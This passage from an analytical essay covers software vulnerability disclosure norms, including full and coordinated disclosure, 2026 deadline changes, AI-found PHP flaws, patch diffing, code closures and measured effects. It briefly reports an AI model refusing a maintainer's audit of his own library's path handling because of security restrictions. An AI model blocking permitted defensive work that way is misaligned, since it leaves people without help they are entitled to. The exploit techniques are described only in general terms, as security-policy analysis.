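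Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This answers much of the objection if officials act quickly. The United States declared COVID-19 a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, about three weeks after the genome appeared. An exemption that depended on such a declaration would have come a third of the way into Moderna's nine weeks. The funding policy has a faster review for emergency research, but it may still take up to 30 days.

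Controlled access can also be fast if the system already exists. During the pandemic, scientists shared millions of virus genomes through GISAID, a database that requires users to register and accept its terms. OpenSAFELY in England and a similar American system let researchers study patients' records without taking copies. These examples show that restricted data can be useful in an emergency. But these systems did not have to support the training of large AI models, so they don't show that every kind of research could proceed at full speed.

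The outbreak exemption does not cover research done before anyone knows which pathogen will cause an outbreak. Several COVID-19 vaccines used a method of stabilising a viral protein that had been developed years earlier on related coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS. Under the proposed levels, some data of this kind would be restricted, and researchers would need approval to use it outside an emergency. Established laboratories could probably get approval, but it would be harder for a small laboratory abroad or a scientist from another field with an unexpected idea. Any resulting delay would be difficult to detect because nobody would know which discovery had come late.

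## How software vulnerability researchers set the delay before publication

Researchers who look for flaws in software usually intend to publish what they find, and mostly argue about how long to wait first. They set the wait in days and announce it in advance, so a change in their norm is easier to date than one in biology. In November 2026 two leading groups, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic, announced shorter waits because AI had made it easier for attackers to find and use the same flaws. Their reasoning depends on a distrust of secrecy that software researchers developed decades earlier.

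### Private reporting after the Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers and disabled thousands of them, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding an emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, the CERT Coordination Center. People who found a software flaw reported it to CERT, which told the vendor (the company or group that maintains the software). Once the vendor had a patch, CERT published a warning that usually left out how the flaw worked.

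CERT set no deadline for vendors, and a vendor that ignored a report lost little because its customers didn't know about the flaw. Researchers complained that their reports went unanswered for months or years. Meanwhile, administrators who could have protected themselves by switching off the faulty program didn't know they needed to.

Attackers sometimes learned about undisclosed flaws anyway. Some administrators shared details on private mailing lists, which put many unfixed flaws in one place. Suelette Dreyfus's *Underground* (1997) recounts how young Australian hackers stole the archive of one such list, Zardoz. They learned about flaws that most people running the software had never heard of.

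### Full disclosure on Bugtraq

In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, an open mailing list where anyone could describe a flaw in detail, including how to exploit it. Publishing the details at once, whether or not a fix exists, became known as full disclosure. Its supporters argued that vendors fixed flaws only when customers could see them, and that attackers might well know about a flaw already. They also wanted users to be able to check a vendor's assurances.

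Full disclosure made attacks easier. In 1996 Elias Levy, who by then moderated the Bugtraq mailing list, published a step-by-step tutorial on the buffer overflow, a common programming mistake that lets an attacker run their own code. Anyone with modest programming skill could now learn a technique that few had understood. The list kept publishing flaws, and in 2000 CERT itself announced that it would normally publish them 45 days after the first report, even if the vendor had no patch.

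The threat of publication puts pressure on vendors only if it is credible, so researchers must sometimes carry it out. When they do, the harm falls mostly on the vendor's customers.

### Microsoft's objection

In the summer of 2001, a worm called Code Red infected more than 350,000 computers running Microsoft's web server. That October, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued in an essay called *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* that researchers who published instructions for exploiting flaws had given worm authors blueprints. He thought administrators didn't need those instructions, any more than someone with a headache needs to know how to cause one before taking an aspirin.

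Culp thought researchers could reveal that a flaw existed but should withhold instructions for exploiting it. His critics replied that administrators couldn't test a patch without the details, and that vendors would go back to ignoring reports if researchers stopped publishing.

Code Red was a poor example for Culp's argument. The company that found the flaw had reported it privately and published its account on the day Microsoft released the patch, about a month before the worm spread. The worm succeeded because so many people had not installed the patch. Code Red is therefore evidence of the danger of the patch gap, the time between the release of a fix and its installation by users, but it provides little evidence about publishing before a fix exists.

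Under the compromise that emerged, now called coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed or fixed delay. The distinction matters because a vendor that has to agree to the date can keep postponing it, as it could under CERT's original system.

In June 2010, Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, told Microsoft about a flaw in Windows XP's help system and asked it to commit to a fix within 60 days. When they could not agree, he published the details five days after his report. Attackers began using the flaw within days. Microsoft released a patch 38 days after the original report, sooner than Ormandy had asked. Publication probably sped up the patch, but it also exposed some users to attacks.

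### Paying for silence

Some people keep software flaws secret to make money rather than to prevent harm. An exploit loses most of its value once the vendor patches the flaw, so sellers have to keep quiet. Charlie Miller, a former NSA employee, described the trade in a 2007 paper. He sold one exploit to a US government agency for $50,000, but another lost its value when Microsoft fixed the flaw before he could complete a sale. By 2015 a broker, Zerodium, was offering $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely.

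Buyers of vulnerabilities also keep them secret. The NSA reportedly used one Windows flaw for more than five years before someone stole the agency's exploit for it and put it online in 2017. Criminals then built the exploit into WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals.

In 2009 Miller and two other researchers, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov, announced a campaign called "No More Free Bugs". They objected that vendors expected skilled people to do valuable work for free. At that year's Pwn2Own, a hacking contest with cash prizes, Miller won with a flaw in Apple's browser that he had kept to himself since the year before, for reasons unrelated to fear of misuse.

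Many vendors now pay bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting a flaw to the vendor. Vendors usually require the finder to stay silent until they have a fix, so they are also paying for secrecy, though for a purpose closer to the public interest. The sums can be small. Willison (2026) describes a flaw that let attackers take over ChatGPT accounts and calls the $5,000 bounty OpenAI paid for it "a bit cheap".

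Researchers have less financial reason to keep vulnerabilities secret as exploits become easier to make, because buyers pay for the ones that are hard to make. The security company Calif, which Willison quotes, used AI to help build an exploit for the messaging app WeChat in about two days, and turned it into a worm in another week. Calif estimated that a larger team would once have needed months to build such a worm. If many teams can do this, a researcher who finds a vulnerability earns less by keeping it secret, unless demand for exploits grows just as fast.

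### Project Zero's 90 days

Google formed Project Zero in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including its competitors' products. The team gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, then published it whether or not a patch was available. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, and Microsoft complained that this felt like a "gotcha". The next month Project Zero added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors about to release a patch. Google applied the same deadline to its own products, though it had a commercial interest in embarrassing Microsoft.

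At first, Project Zero published a vulnerability's details soon after the vendor released a patch. In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days even if the patch came early, so that users had time to install it. In 2021 it adopted a "90 + 30" rule, which gave vendors 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 to install it before the team published the details.

In 2021, Project Zero planned to shorten both periods gradually and suggested 84 and 28 days for 2022, but it never made those reductions. Project Zero therefore wanted shorter delays before the recent advances in AI, and that timing matters when judging what caused the changes of 2026.

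### The PHP flaws, August to October 2026

PHP is a programming language that, by some estimates, runs more than 70% of websites. In 2026 researchers found two related flaws in it that let an attacker take over a server without logging in. One arose when a request used up PHP's memory while PHP was still preparing data, and PHP later treated the half-prepared data as valid.

Most of the dates below come from The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The date of the first known attack attempts comes from Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026).

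| Date | Event | Days since first report |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the memory problem; the security team can't agree on a fix | |
| 11 August 2026 | Calif and OpenAI separately report how serious it is | 0 |
| 24 August | Wiz, another security company, reports both flaws | 13 |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports further ways to attack | 38 |
| 17 October | First known attempts to exploit the flaws | 67 |
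| 20 October | The flaws' catalogue numbers leak, and PHP announces the coming patch | 70 |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patch, a day earlier than planned | 71 |

The team had known about the memory problem for two years without fixing it. Every possible fix risked breaking something, the team made decisions by consensus, and nobody had found a way to use the problem in a serious attack. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit organisation that funds much of the work, called the delay "a structural failure". The fix became its top priority when outsiders reported a working attack. They did so privately, so a credible threat was enough to move the maintainers and no public shaming was needed. (Wiz's timeline, which Willison quotes, has PHP acknowledging its reports and starting a coordinated fix only on 21 September. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Wiz meant only the handling of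 its own reports.)

Three organisations reported the same underlying problem within two weeks, but their findings were not fully independent. Calif was working in an OpenAI programme, and both Calif and Wiz used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers who use the same tool are more likely to find the same problem at about the same time, and attackers may get a similar tool.

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patch. The attacker may have found the flaws independently or heard about them from one of the many organisations preparing for the release. A shorter embargo limits the damage in both cases, while telling fewer people helps only against leaks.

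The embargo failed on 20 October. After the catalogue numbers leaked, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The software supplier Chainguard, which had received the patch early to prepare, then released it before everyone else, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The PHP Foundation complained that attackers could study the patch while other users were still waiting.

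Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline, and the expected wave of hacked websites mostly did not come (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). But the patch covered only recent versions of PHP. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive it, and even a longer embargo would not have given their owners a patch.

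### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI turned the PHP response into a general plan for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then write a fix and test it, partly by asking AI models to find a way around it.
2. Organisations that protect many users, such as hosting companies, get an early warning so that they can prepare.
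3. Governments join the response.
4. The maintainers tell more distributors and operators once the fix and the publication date are settled.
5. The maintainers release the patch, and everyone involved helps users install it.

The plan doesn't set a number of days. Maintainers make the final decision about who learns what, and the group reconsiders the date if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it, or work on the fix stalls. This fits OpenAI's earlier policy for reporting flaws in other organisations' software, which *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced. C# Corner's *OpenAI's New Approach to Third-Party Vulnerabilities* describes that policy's timelines as open-ended by default.

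Each stage protects more users before publication but adds people who can reveal the vulnerability, either through carelessness or by deciding to act alone. Both kinds of leak happened with PHP. OpenAI has asked maintainers and researchers how to weigh early warning against the risk of leaks, and how long the delay before publication should be.

### The November 2026 deadlines

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had released a patch. The delay is now 90 days and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028. The old rule let a vendor keep the details private for up to 120 days, so the longest ordinary wait will have fallen by three quarters by 2028.

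Silvanovich gives three reasons. AI has made it more likely that several people, including attackers, will find the same flaw during the embargo. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the extra 30 days gave users "a false sense of secrecy". Finally, Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over each one.

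Before deciding, the team consulted the vendors to which it reports most often. The vendors worried that cutting the delay immediately would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also expected to neglect more serious flaws from other sources to meet Project Zero's deadline. A vendor that saw no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero phased in the change because it accepted that a longer embargo still does some good in the short term.

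In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cut its 90-day disclosure limit to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for all others, starting with flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. It expects that if one model can find a flaw, another will too, and says it is already seeing more rediscovery. The announcement gives no rediscovery rate, so outsiders can't use the claim to calculate how long an embargo should last.

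| | Project Zero | Anthropic | OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028 | From 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | None; maintainers decide |
| Does severity change the wait? | No | Yes | The plan covers only critical flaws |
| Full details after a patch | On the original schedule | 30 days later | No fixed period |
| If attackers are already using the flaw | Google's separate policy applies | 7 days | The group reconsiders the date |

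The two deadlines reflect different views of severity. Silvanovich argues that attackers are no more likely to find a serious flaw than a minor one, so severity should not affect the date. That is right about the chance of rediscovery, but a serious flaw does more damage if attackers find it. Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws makes sense if it gets vendors to patch them first. If vendors miss the deadline, however, Anthropic will publish the most dangerous flaws earliest.

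In the PHP case, a fixed deadline could have led to publication before the patch was ready. Counting from the first report on 11 August, a 60-day deadline would have expired on 10 October, eleven days before the patch, and a 30-day deadline on 10 September, nearly six weeks before it. The maintainers were by then working through weekends, so a stricter deadline might not have brought the patch much sooner. Anthropic allows longer for some flaws that can't be fixed quickly, and might have done so here.

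Smaller projects have less room to speed up. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the free file-copying program rclone, as saying that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters of the recent reports pointed to something worth examining. The time needed to get a catalogue number for a flaw had also grown, from two or three days to three or four weeks, which could take up almost all of a 30-day deadline.

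Vendors that hurry may also release bad patches. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) links a week of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations to rushed patching. It also reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP had to repair one of its October fixes in November because it was incomplete. Both deadlines are based on the assumption that AI will help vendors write and test patches about as much as it helps researchers find flaws. Anthropic offers maintainers free tools for this, and supplies a patch or workaround with its reports where it can.

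### Why easier attacks led to earlier publication

Project Zero and Anthropic both justify their new deadlines partly by the growing chance of rediscovery, which makes the last weeks of a long embargo less useful. The software community has thus responded to easier exploitation by publishing sooner, contrary to the original claim.

Other causes contributed. Project Zero had wanted shorter deadlines since 2021, and a fixed schedule saves it work. But it did not shorten them for five years, which suggests that something new was needed to overcome the vendors' resistance, most likely AI. Anthropic sells models that find flaws, so it benefits when people believe that such models are powerful. But it could have advertised their power without adopting a deadline that annoys the maintainers it works with. No government appears to have required either change, unlike the December secrecy in cryptography.

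It is unclear how far the rest of the field will follow. Emily Fox of the software company Red Hat argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026) that the speed of AI can't override the need for a process built on human trust. The field has not returned to full disclosure either. The PHP Foundation blamed Chainguard for publishing hours early, even though the release was due the same day. Researchers still think that a finder should warn the maintainers first and keep to the agreed date, but Project Zero and Anthropic have changed how far away that date should be.

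### What researchers still hold back

Some flaws have no quick fix. Project Zero reported Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, to chip makers in June 2017, and the details came out only in January 2018. Silvanovich says the team will keep making such exceptions, though rarely. Anthropic will negotiate longer timelines for flaws in critical infrastructure and other hard-to-update software, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Attackers may still be able to find such flaws easily.

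Anthropic also waits 30 days after a patch, down from 45, before it shares full technical details. Project Zero has dropped its equivalent wait because it thinks attackers can get the details from the patch itself. If a vendor patches a flaw on day 29 of a 30-day deadline, Project Zero will therefore publish the details a day later, while Anthropic would give the vendor's users another month.

Anthropic's shorter deadlines do not apply to flaws that AI has reported and no human has reviewed, because many such reports are wrong. Between July and mid-October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. But if AI keeps finding flaws faster than people can check them, a growing share of real flaws will go unreviewed and will not be covered by the deadlines meant to get them fixed.

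## Source code and patches as clues for attackers

An embargo hides a flaw until developers publish a fix, but attackers can then use the fix to find the flaw. The problem is worst for open-source software, whose source code (the text that programmers write) anyone may read and reuse. Its developers usually review changes in public, so attackers can study a fix before users can install it. AI has made finding flaws this way much easier. Some maintainers now keep unfinished fixes private, and in 2026 a software company and a public health service closed code that had been public.

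### How a fix reveals the flaw

Suppose a web server is meant to send visitors only the files in one folder, but a visitor can reach other files by putting a disguised "../" ("go up one folder") in the address. The developers add a line that rejects such addresses. Anyone who compares the old and new code can find the flaw from the added line and attack any server that still runs the old version.

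Closed programs have the same problem, because attackers can compare the finished program before and after an update. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues automated much of this work with software that looked for checks a patch had added, then calculated inputs that the old version would accept and the new one would refuse. Browser makers have struggled with attacks derived from patches for years. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, argues that because of language models, every public repository (the online store of a project's code and its history) now faces them too.

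Linux developers often relied on the large number of changes to hide the important ones. They fixed a flaw in public without mentioning security, and told only a closed list of engineers why it mattered. In spring 2026 Hyunwoo Kim did this after noticing that the fixes for a flaw called Copy Fail were insufficient. Someone outside the list recognised the change's purpose and announced it, which ended the embargo. Another researcher had independently reported the same flaw nine hours after Kim.

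jefftk (2026), in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, showed a Linux security fix to three AI models and asked whether it looked like a security patch. All three recognised it. Given only the changed lines, one model was sure, one thought it probable and one thought it improbable. This was one attempt per model, with no harmless changes for comparison, so it doesn't show how many false alarms an attacker would have to sort through.

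A public fix can also expose users who have no update to install. Developers often fix the newest version of their code first and copy the fix into older, released versions later, or never. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) describes research on finding these missing fixes, which used to be very hard and is now very easy.

To avoid giving attackers clues, many open-source projects write security fixes on a private copy of the code and publish them only when a release is ready. But fewer people then check the fixes, and the private copies make more work for maintainers. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, considered putting fixes straight into the public code rather than keeping a dozen on separate branches and hoping they would not conflict at release time.

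### Ten minutes in the OCaml project

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, published a fix in August 2026 for cohttp, an OCaml library that handles web traffic. The flaw resembled the "../" example. Madhavapeddy (2026) writes in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that someone found the flaw using Claude Fable and that the report reached him privately through the trading firm Jane Street.

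Before studying the proposed patch, he asked his own AI agents to look for problems in how the library handled file paths. Claude Fable refused because of its security restrictions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related flaws. His agent then wrote a working exploit in under a minute. Later he posted the fix publicly for wider review, which normally takes a few days. Within about ten minutes, his website received requests attempting the same kind of attack.

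The server's logs record what arrived and when, but not why anyone sent it. Automated programs have tried disguised "../" requests on websites for many years, so the timing means little unless we know how many the site gets on an ordinary day. If they come every few minutes, it is quite likely that one arrived within ten minutes of the fix by chance. Logs from one site could also understate the danger, since an attacker who read the fix might have attacked a different server. Comparing traffic before and after many fixes, across many projects, would answer the question far better.

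The result from Madhavapeddy's own agents is stronger evidence, because other people can repeat it. It suggests that a rough description can be enough to find a flaw, which is what Bostrom meant by an attention hazard. Madhavapeddy also cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their official descriptions and 7% without them. Official descriptions contain more than a rumour does, but today's models are far stronger than GPT-4. Madhavapeddy also knew that there was a real flaw to find, whereas an attacker who follows every rumour will spend some effort on false ones.

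### Cal.com closes its code

Cal.com, which makes software for booking appointments, published its code for five years before closing the code behind its commercial service on 14 April 2026. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet, the co-founder and chief executive, gave security as the only reason. He wrote that finding flaws used to take a skilled person a long time, but AI can now scan a whole codebase systematically, and he compared publishing code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". He added that each AI scanner found different flaws, so the company could not tell when its code was safe.

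Cal.com left a reduced edition, Cal.diy, open to everyone. It's FOSS's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* reports that Cal.diy lacks features including team accounts, company-wide sign-in and automated workflows. Cal.diy's documentation recommends it only for "personal, non-production use" and directs commercial users to the paid product.

Some evidence suggests that Cal.com closed its code for security reasons. According to WhyOps, a security firm used AI in January to find flaws in Cal.com's service that would have let an attacker take over accounts completely. Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* (2026) reports that Pumfleet said Cal.com would open its code again if the situation changed.

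There are also signs of a commercial motive. The features missing from Cal.diy are mostly ones that companies pay for. Cal.com had already rewritten how its commercial product handled logins and data, so the public code matched the live service less closely than Pumfleet's comparison suggests. Discourse (2026), which makes open-source forum software, called security "a convenient frame" for such decisions. It pointed out that competitors can copy open code and sell a cheaper version, and that investors dislike giving code away.

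Both motives remain possible, because the features that companies pay for also handle the most sensitive data. A better test would be whether Cal.com reopens its code if scanning becomes reliable enough to remove Pumfleet's stated worry.

### Who followed and who refused

Pumfleet wrote on LinkedIn that "open source is dead," according to FOSS Force. No reliable count exists of companies that agreed with him, and no well-known company appears to have cited Cal.com and followed it. Discourse, whose software runs more than 22,000 online communities, publicly refused to follow.

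The largest documented closure since then was at NHS England, the public body that runs the health service in England. In early May, it told its teams to make their repositories private unless they obtained an exception. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) explains that NHS England acted after receiving reports of flaws through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Estimates of the number of repositories closed by mid-May ranged from nearly 200 to over 850. Independent researchers had already copied the affected code.

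NHS England does not sell this software, so competition can't explain its decision. That makes it a clearer case than Cal.com of an organisation closing its source code because exploitation had become easier, although managers may also have feared blame for a breach.

Within days, more than 2,000 people signed a petition against the change, and on 14 May the government's digital service told public bodies to keep publishing code by default. The officials accepted in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* that publication can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty" and speed up analysis, but argued that most of the danger comes from the flaws themselves and from slow repairs.

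NHS England has continued to withdraw public code. Näder (2026), who works for a group that campaigns for open public code, reports in *Public code does not stay public by itself* that about a third of the repositories in four NHS-related organisations have gone private since May, at least 152 of them since the start of September. The withdrawn material includes code for producing health statistics, which suggests that teams are applying a general rule rather than judging what an attacker could use.

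Kobie (2026), in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*, reports that the security company ControlPlane found serious flaws and leaked login details in the UK government's open source code. Hiding the code would make the login details harder for new attackers to find, but anyone with an old copy could still use them until the owner changed them.

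### Whether closing code protects it

Discourse and others argue against closing code because it stops outsiders from helping to find flaws, attackers can use AI on closed programs anyway, and owners of open code can run the same scans as attackers and fix the flaws first. The argument that attackers can use AI on closed programs resembles Kerckhoffs's principle that security should not depend on hiding a design.

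Discourse has received security patches from hundreds of outside developers, but such help may matter less as AI improves. Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that maintainers can now run models as good as almost any security researcher. If so, Cal.com can get much of the same help by scanning its code in private.

Cal.com loses findings from people who spot flaws its own scans miss. *CVE-2026-16624*, a later entry in the public OSV catalogue, describes a flaw in the Cal.diy repository that let any logged-in user steal booking data from other teams. If the commercial code once shared a flaw like this, outsiders could no longer find it by reading that code.

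The argument that AI can examine closed programs depends on what attackers can obtain. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that AI increasingly helps people work out how a compiled program works without its source code. This is a serious problem for the makers of phone apps and routers, whose customers hold a copy of the program. Cal.com runs its service on its own servers, so attackers see only the part that reaches the browser and the server's replies to their requests. Discourse accepts that closing the code hides some of what happens on the server. Closing it therefore probably makes a hosted service harder to attack, but nobody in this dispute has measured by how much.

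Owners can find many flaws themselves. Discourse fixed 50 security problems in one monthly release after scans with GPT-5.4. Discourse's system examines each part of the program separately, then an agent tries to prove each suspected flaw by making a test fail on a working copy of the software. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that British government departments found more than 400 flaws by testing their own systems with leading models.

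The cost is harder to judge. Discourse estimates that a full scan costs about $2,000 at list price but about $50 on a $200-a-month subscription, because AI companies subsidise subscriptions. Scanning monthly would cost about $600 a year with the subsidy and $24,000 without it. A company that used to spend tens of thousands of dollars a year on outside security checks could afford even the higher figure, but most volunteers could not.

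Scanning the code once is also not enough, because developers keep changing it and new models find flaws that older ones missed. In *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (apenwarr, 2026), the chief executive of the networking company Tailscale predicts that the best models will become more expensive while those a year behind become very cheap. In the same discussion, Pumfleet complains that he can't check his code with Mythos because he has no access to it. If attackers get a better model than the code's owner has, a clean scan offers little reassurance, and temporarily closing the source makes more sense. Valsorda expected open models to catch up within one to three months, in which case the closure would be short.

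### More reports than maintainers can check

Finding flaws protects users only if someone checks and repairs them. Much open-source software depends on volunteers. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that AI coding tools add to maintainers' work while many projects lack reliable funding for upkeep. Madhavapeddy notes that fixing a flaw without breaking anything else takes much more work than finding it.

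Some projects have cut back on inviting vulnerability reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped accepting them for a month in the summer of 2026. Valsorda at first thought this went too far, but later could no longer argue that answering reports was the best way to protect users. Discourse still accepts reports but has paused cash rewards, because AI produces so many findings that it is hard to pay for them fairly.

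Better reports would help. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* describes organisations with access to Mythos as experienced enough to check their findings before submitting them. Tailscale's chief executive suggests that maintainers use AI to reject bad submissions, though somebody has to set that up and pay for it.

Closing the code would reduce the number of reports, but the flaws would remain. It would also be impractical for a project like cohttp, which other programmers need to build into their own software and which relies on their contributions.

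### Hiding the fix instead of the code

Projects that keep their code open have several other ways to protect users.

| Measure | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write the fix in private | Attackers can't study it before release | Fewer people review it |
| Release updates faster | Users are exposed for less time | Some developers can't reach their users' machines |
| Turn off the affected feature | Protects users before a fix exists | A public instruction to do so hints at the flaw |
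| Give distributors the fix early | Many users can update on release day | Each recipient may leak it |

Private fixes and fast releases work best together, because a private fix gives attackers a clue once it is released. Discourse can update every forum it hosts within hours. Google sends small, frequent updates directly to users of its Chrome browser. Madhavapeddy can do neither, because other people decide when to install a new version of an OCaml library. According to a reader's comment on Schneier (2026), *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, his proposals also include "virtual patching", in which a network company blocks requests that look like the attack before they reach the server. This could protect an unpatched server against the cohttp flaw if the filter recognised every way of disguising "../".

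Copy Fail shows that administrators cannot always turn off a vulnerable feature. They could disable the faulty component on some Linux systems, but Red Hat had built it into the core of its system, where they could not switch it off in the same way. Copy Fail also shows why distributors need early access. The finders reported the flaw to the main Linux developers before announcing it publicly, but several major distributors had no update ready when the announcement came.

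Giving only some people early access risks leaks, as in the PHP case, and excludes others who might have helped with the repair. jefftk therefore favours very short embargoes that get shorter as AI speeds up defenders' work. A few days of warning may be enough for a distributor that can test and ship an update automatically, but not for a volunteer who has to write the fix after work.

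## Measured effects of publishing and of restricting

The case for an embargo or for closed code depends on how attackers react to a publication and on how soon someone else would have found the same flaw. Economists and security researchers have measured both, mostly with data from 2002 to 2017. Publication led to earlier attacks but also to faster repairs. Estimates of rediscovery differ more than tenfold, depending on whose discoveries the researchers counted. Fewer people have measured the drawbacks of restriction, and the most useful studies of them are about biology and wartime patents.

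### Attacks before and after publication

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots, computers that exist only to record attacks. Ordinary users have no reason to contact a honeypot, so its traffic is easier to interpret than a real server's. The researchers recorded traffic in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and counted attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws. At the time, each flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched.

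To isolate the effect of publication, the study compared the change in attacks on published flaws with the change in attacks on flaws that were still secret. On average, publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a published flaw removed 0.48. But the calculation appears to contain a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, and the results count this drop of 1.96 as a rise. With the sign corrected, publication adds about 0.25 attacks a day and patching makes almost no difference.

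The researchers also ran regressions that do not depend on this calculation, but their results conflict on the effect of patches. In one, which compares each flaw with itself over time, publication adds 0.11 attacks a day and a patch adds another 0.17. In another, which accounts for how long a flaw has been public, a patch sharply reduces attacks if the flaw has already been published but causes a spike if it was still secret.

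The estimates are unstable partly because attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws. Each method points to more attacks after publication, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Honeypots also record attempts rather than damage, and an attempt does no harm to a patched computer.

The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when a flaw had no patch, and 16 days after when the patch came out at the same time. This suggests that attackers were already using patches as clues in 2003, although flaws that already had a patch at publication may differ from the rest in other ways.

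### Full and coordinated disclosure compared

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) draws on far more data. In LSE Business Review, the two researchers describe a log of 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms. According to Bhattacharya's seminar summary of the paper, the alerts date from 2006 and 2007 and came from intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network for signs of attack.

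Mitra and Ransbotham compared flaws that finders published immediately with flaws they first reported privately. After immediate publication, attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms, and a firm not yet targeted was more likely to be targeted on any given day. But the attacks also ended sooner, and their total number was about the same.

The researchers think attacks ended sooner because firms had put defences in place earlier, which led attackers to move on to other flaws. That is plausible, but the alerts show only that the attacks stopped. Attackers may also abandon a flaw because they have already hit the targets they wanted.

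Even when the total number of attacks is the same, full disclosure can do more harm because it shifts attacks towards the period before a firm has a defence, when they usually do more damage. In their LSE article, Mitra and Ransbotham still decline to conclude that private reporting is better. They note that poorer or less sophisticated parts of society may bear more of the burden of whichever policy researchers choose.

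Full disclosure had a larger effect when more flaws were being disclosed at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may choose periods when security staff have many flaws to deal with. If that is still true, full disclosure is riskier in 2026, when the number of disclosed flaws has more than doubled in a year.

The main weakness of the comparison is that finders chose which flaws to publish immediately. Flaws published in frustration after a vendor ignores a report may differ in kind from flaws whose vendors cooperate. Records of a flaw's technical characteristics do not include the finder's reasons for publishing.

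The same difficulty affects research on paid markets, in which a company buys a flaw from its finder and arranges for its disclosure. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) found that attackers were no less likely to exploit flaws from these markets, but took longer to do so and generated fewer alerts. A later version of the paper also found a lower risk of exploitation. Kannan and Telang's model had predicted that private buyers would leak information, but leaks evidently did not cancel out the benefits, unless the flaws sold were harder to exploit to begin with.

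### Whether disclosure speeds up patches

A companion study by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested the old Bugtraq argument that publication forces vendors to act. It combined CERT records with a database of publicly reported flaws. Arora and colleagues report that vendors patched sooner after early disclosure, and also when CERT made the disclosure. In the version published in 2010, disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

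This estimate may be too high if finders tend to publish when they know a patch is nearly ready. But the effect is in the same direction as in individual cases such as Ormandy's Windows flaw.

There is less evidence on how well deadlines work in 2026. When Anthropic shortened its deadlines in November, it acknowledged that some serious flaws it had reported were still unpublished after its own 90-day limit had passed. It gave the maintainers another 30 days. It did not say how many flaws were overdue, so outsiders can't tell how often maintainers miss a 90-day deadline. Vendors also have less reason to hurry if they know that a finder doesn't enforce its deadlines.

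### How often someone else finds the same flaw

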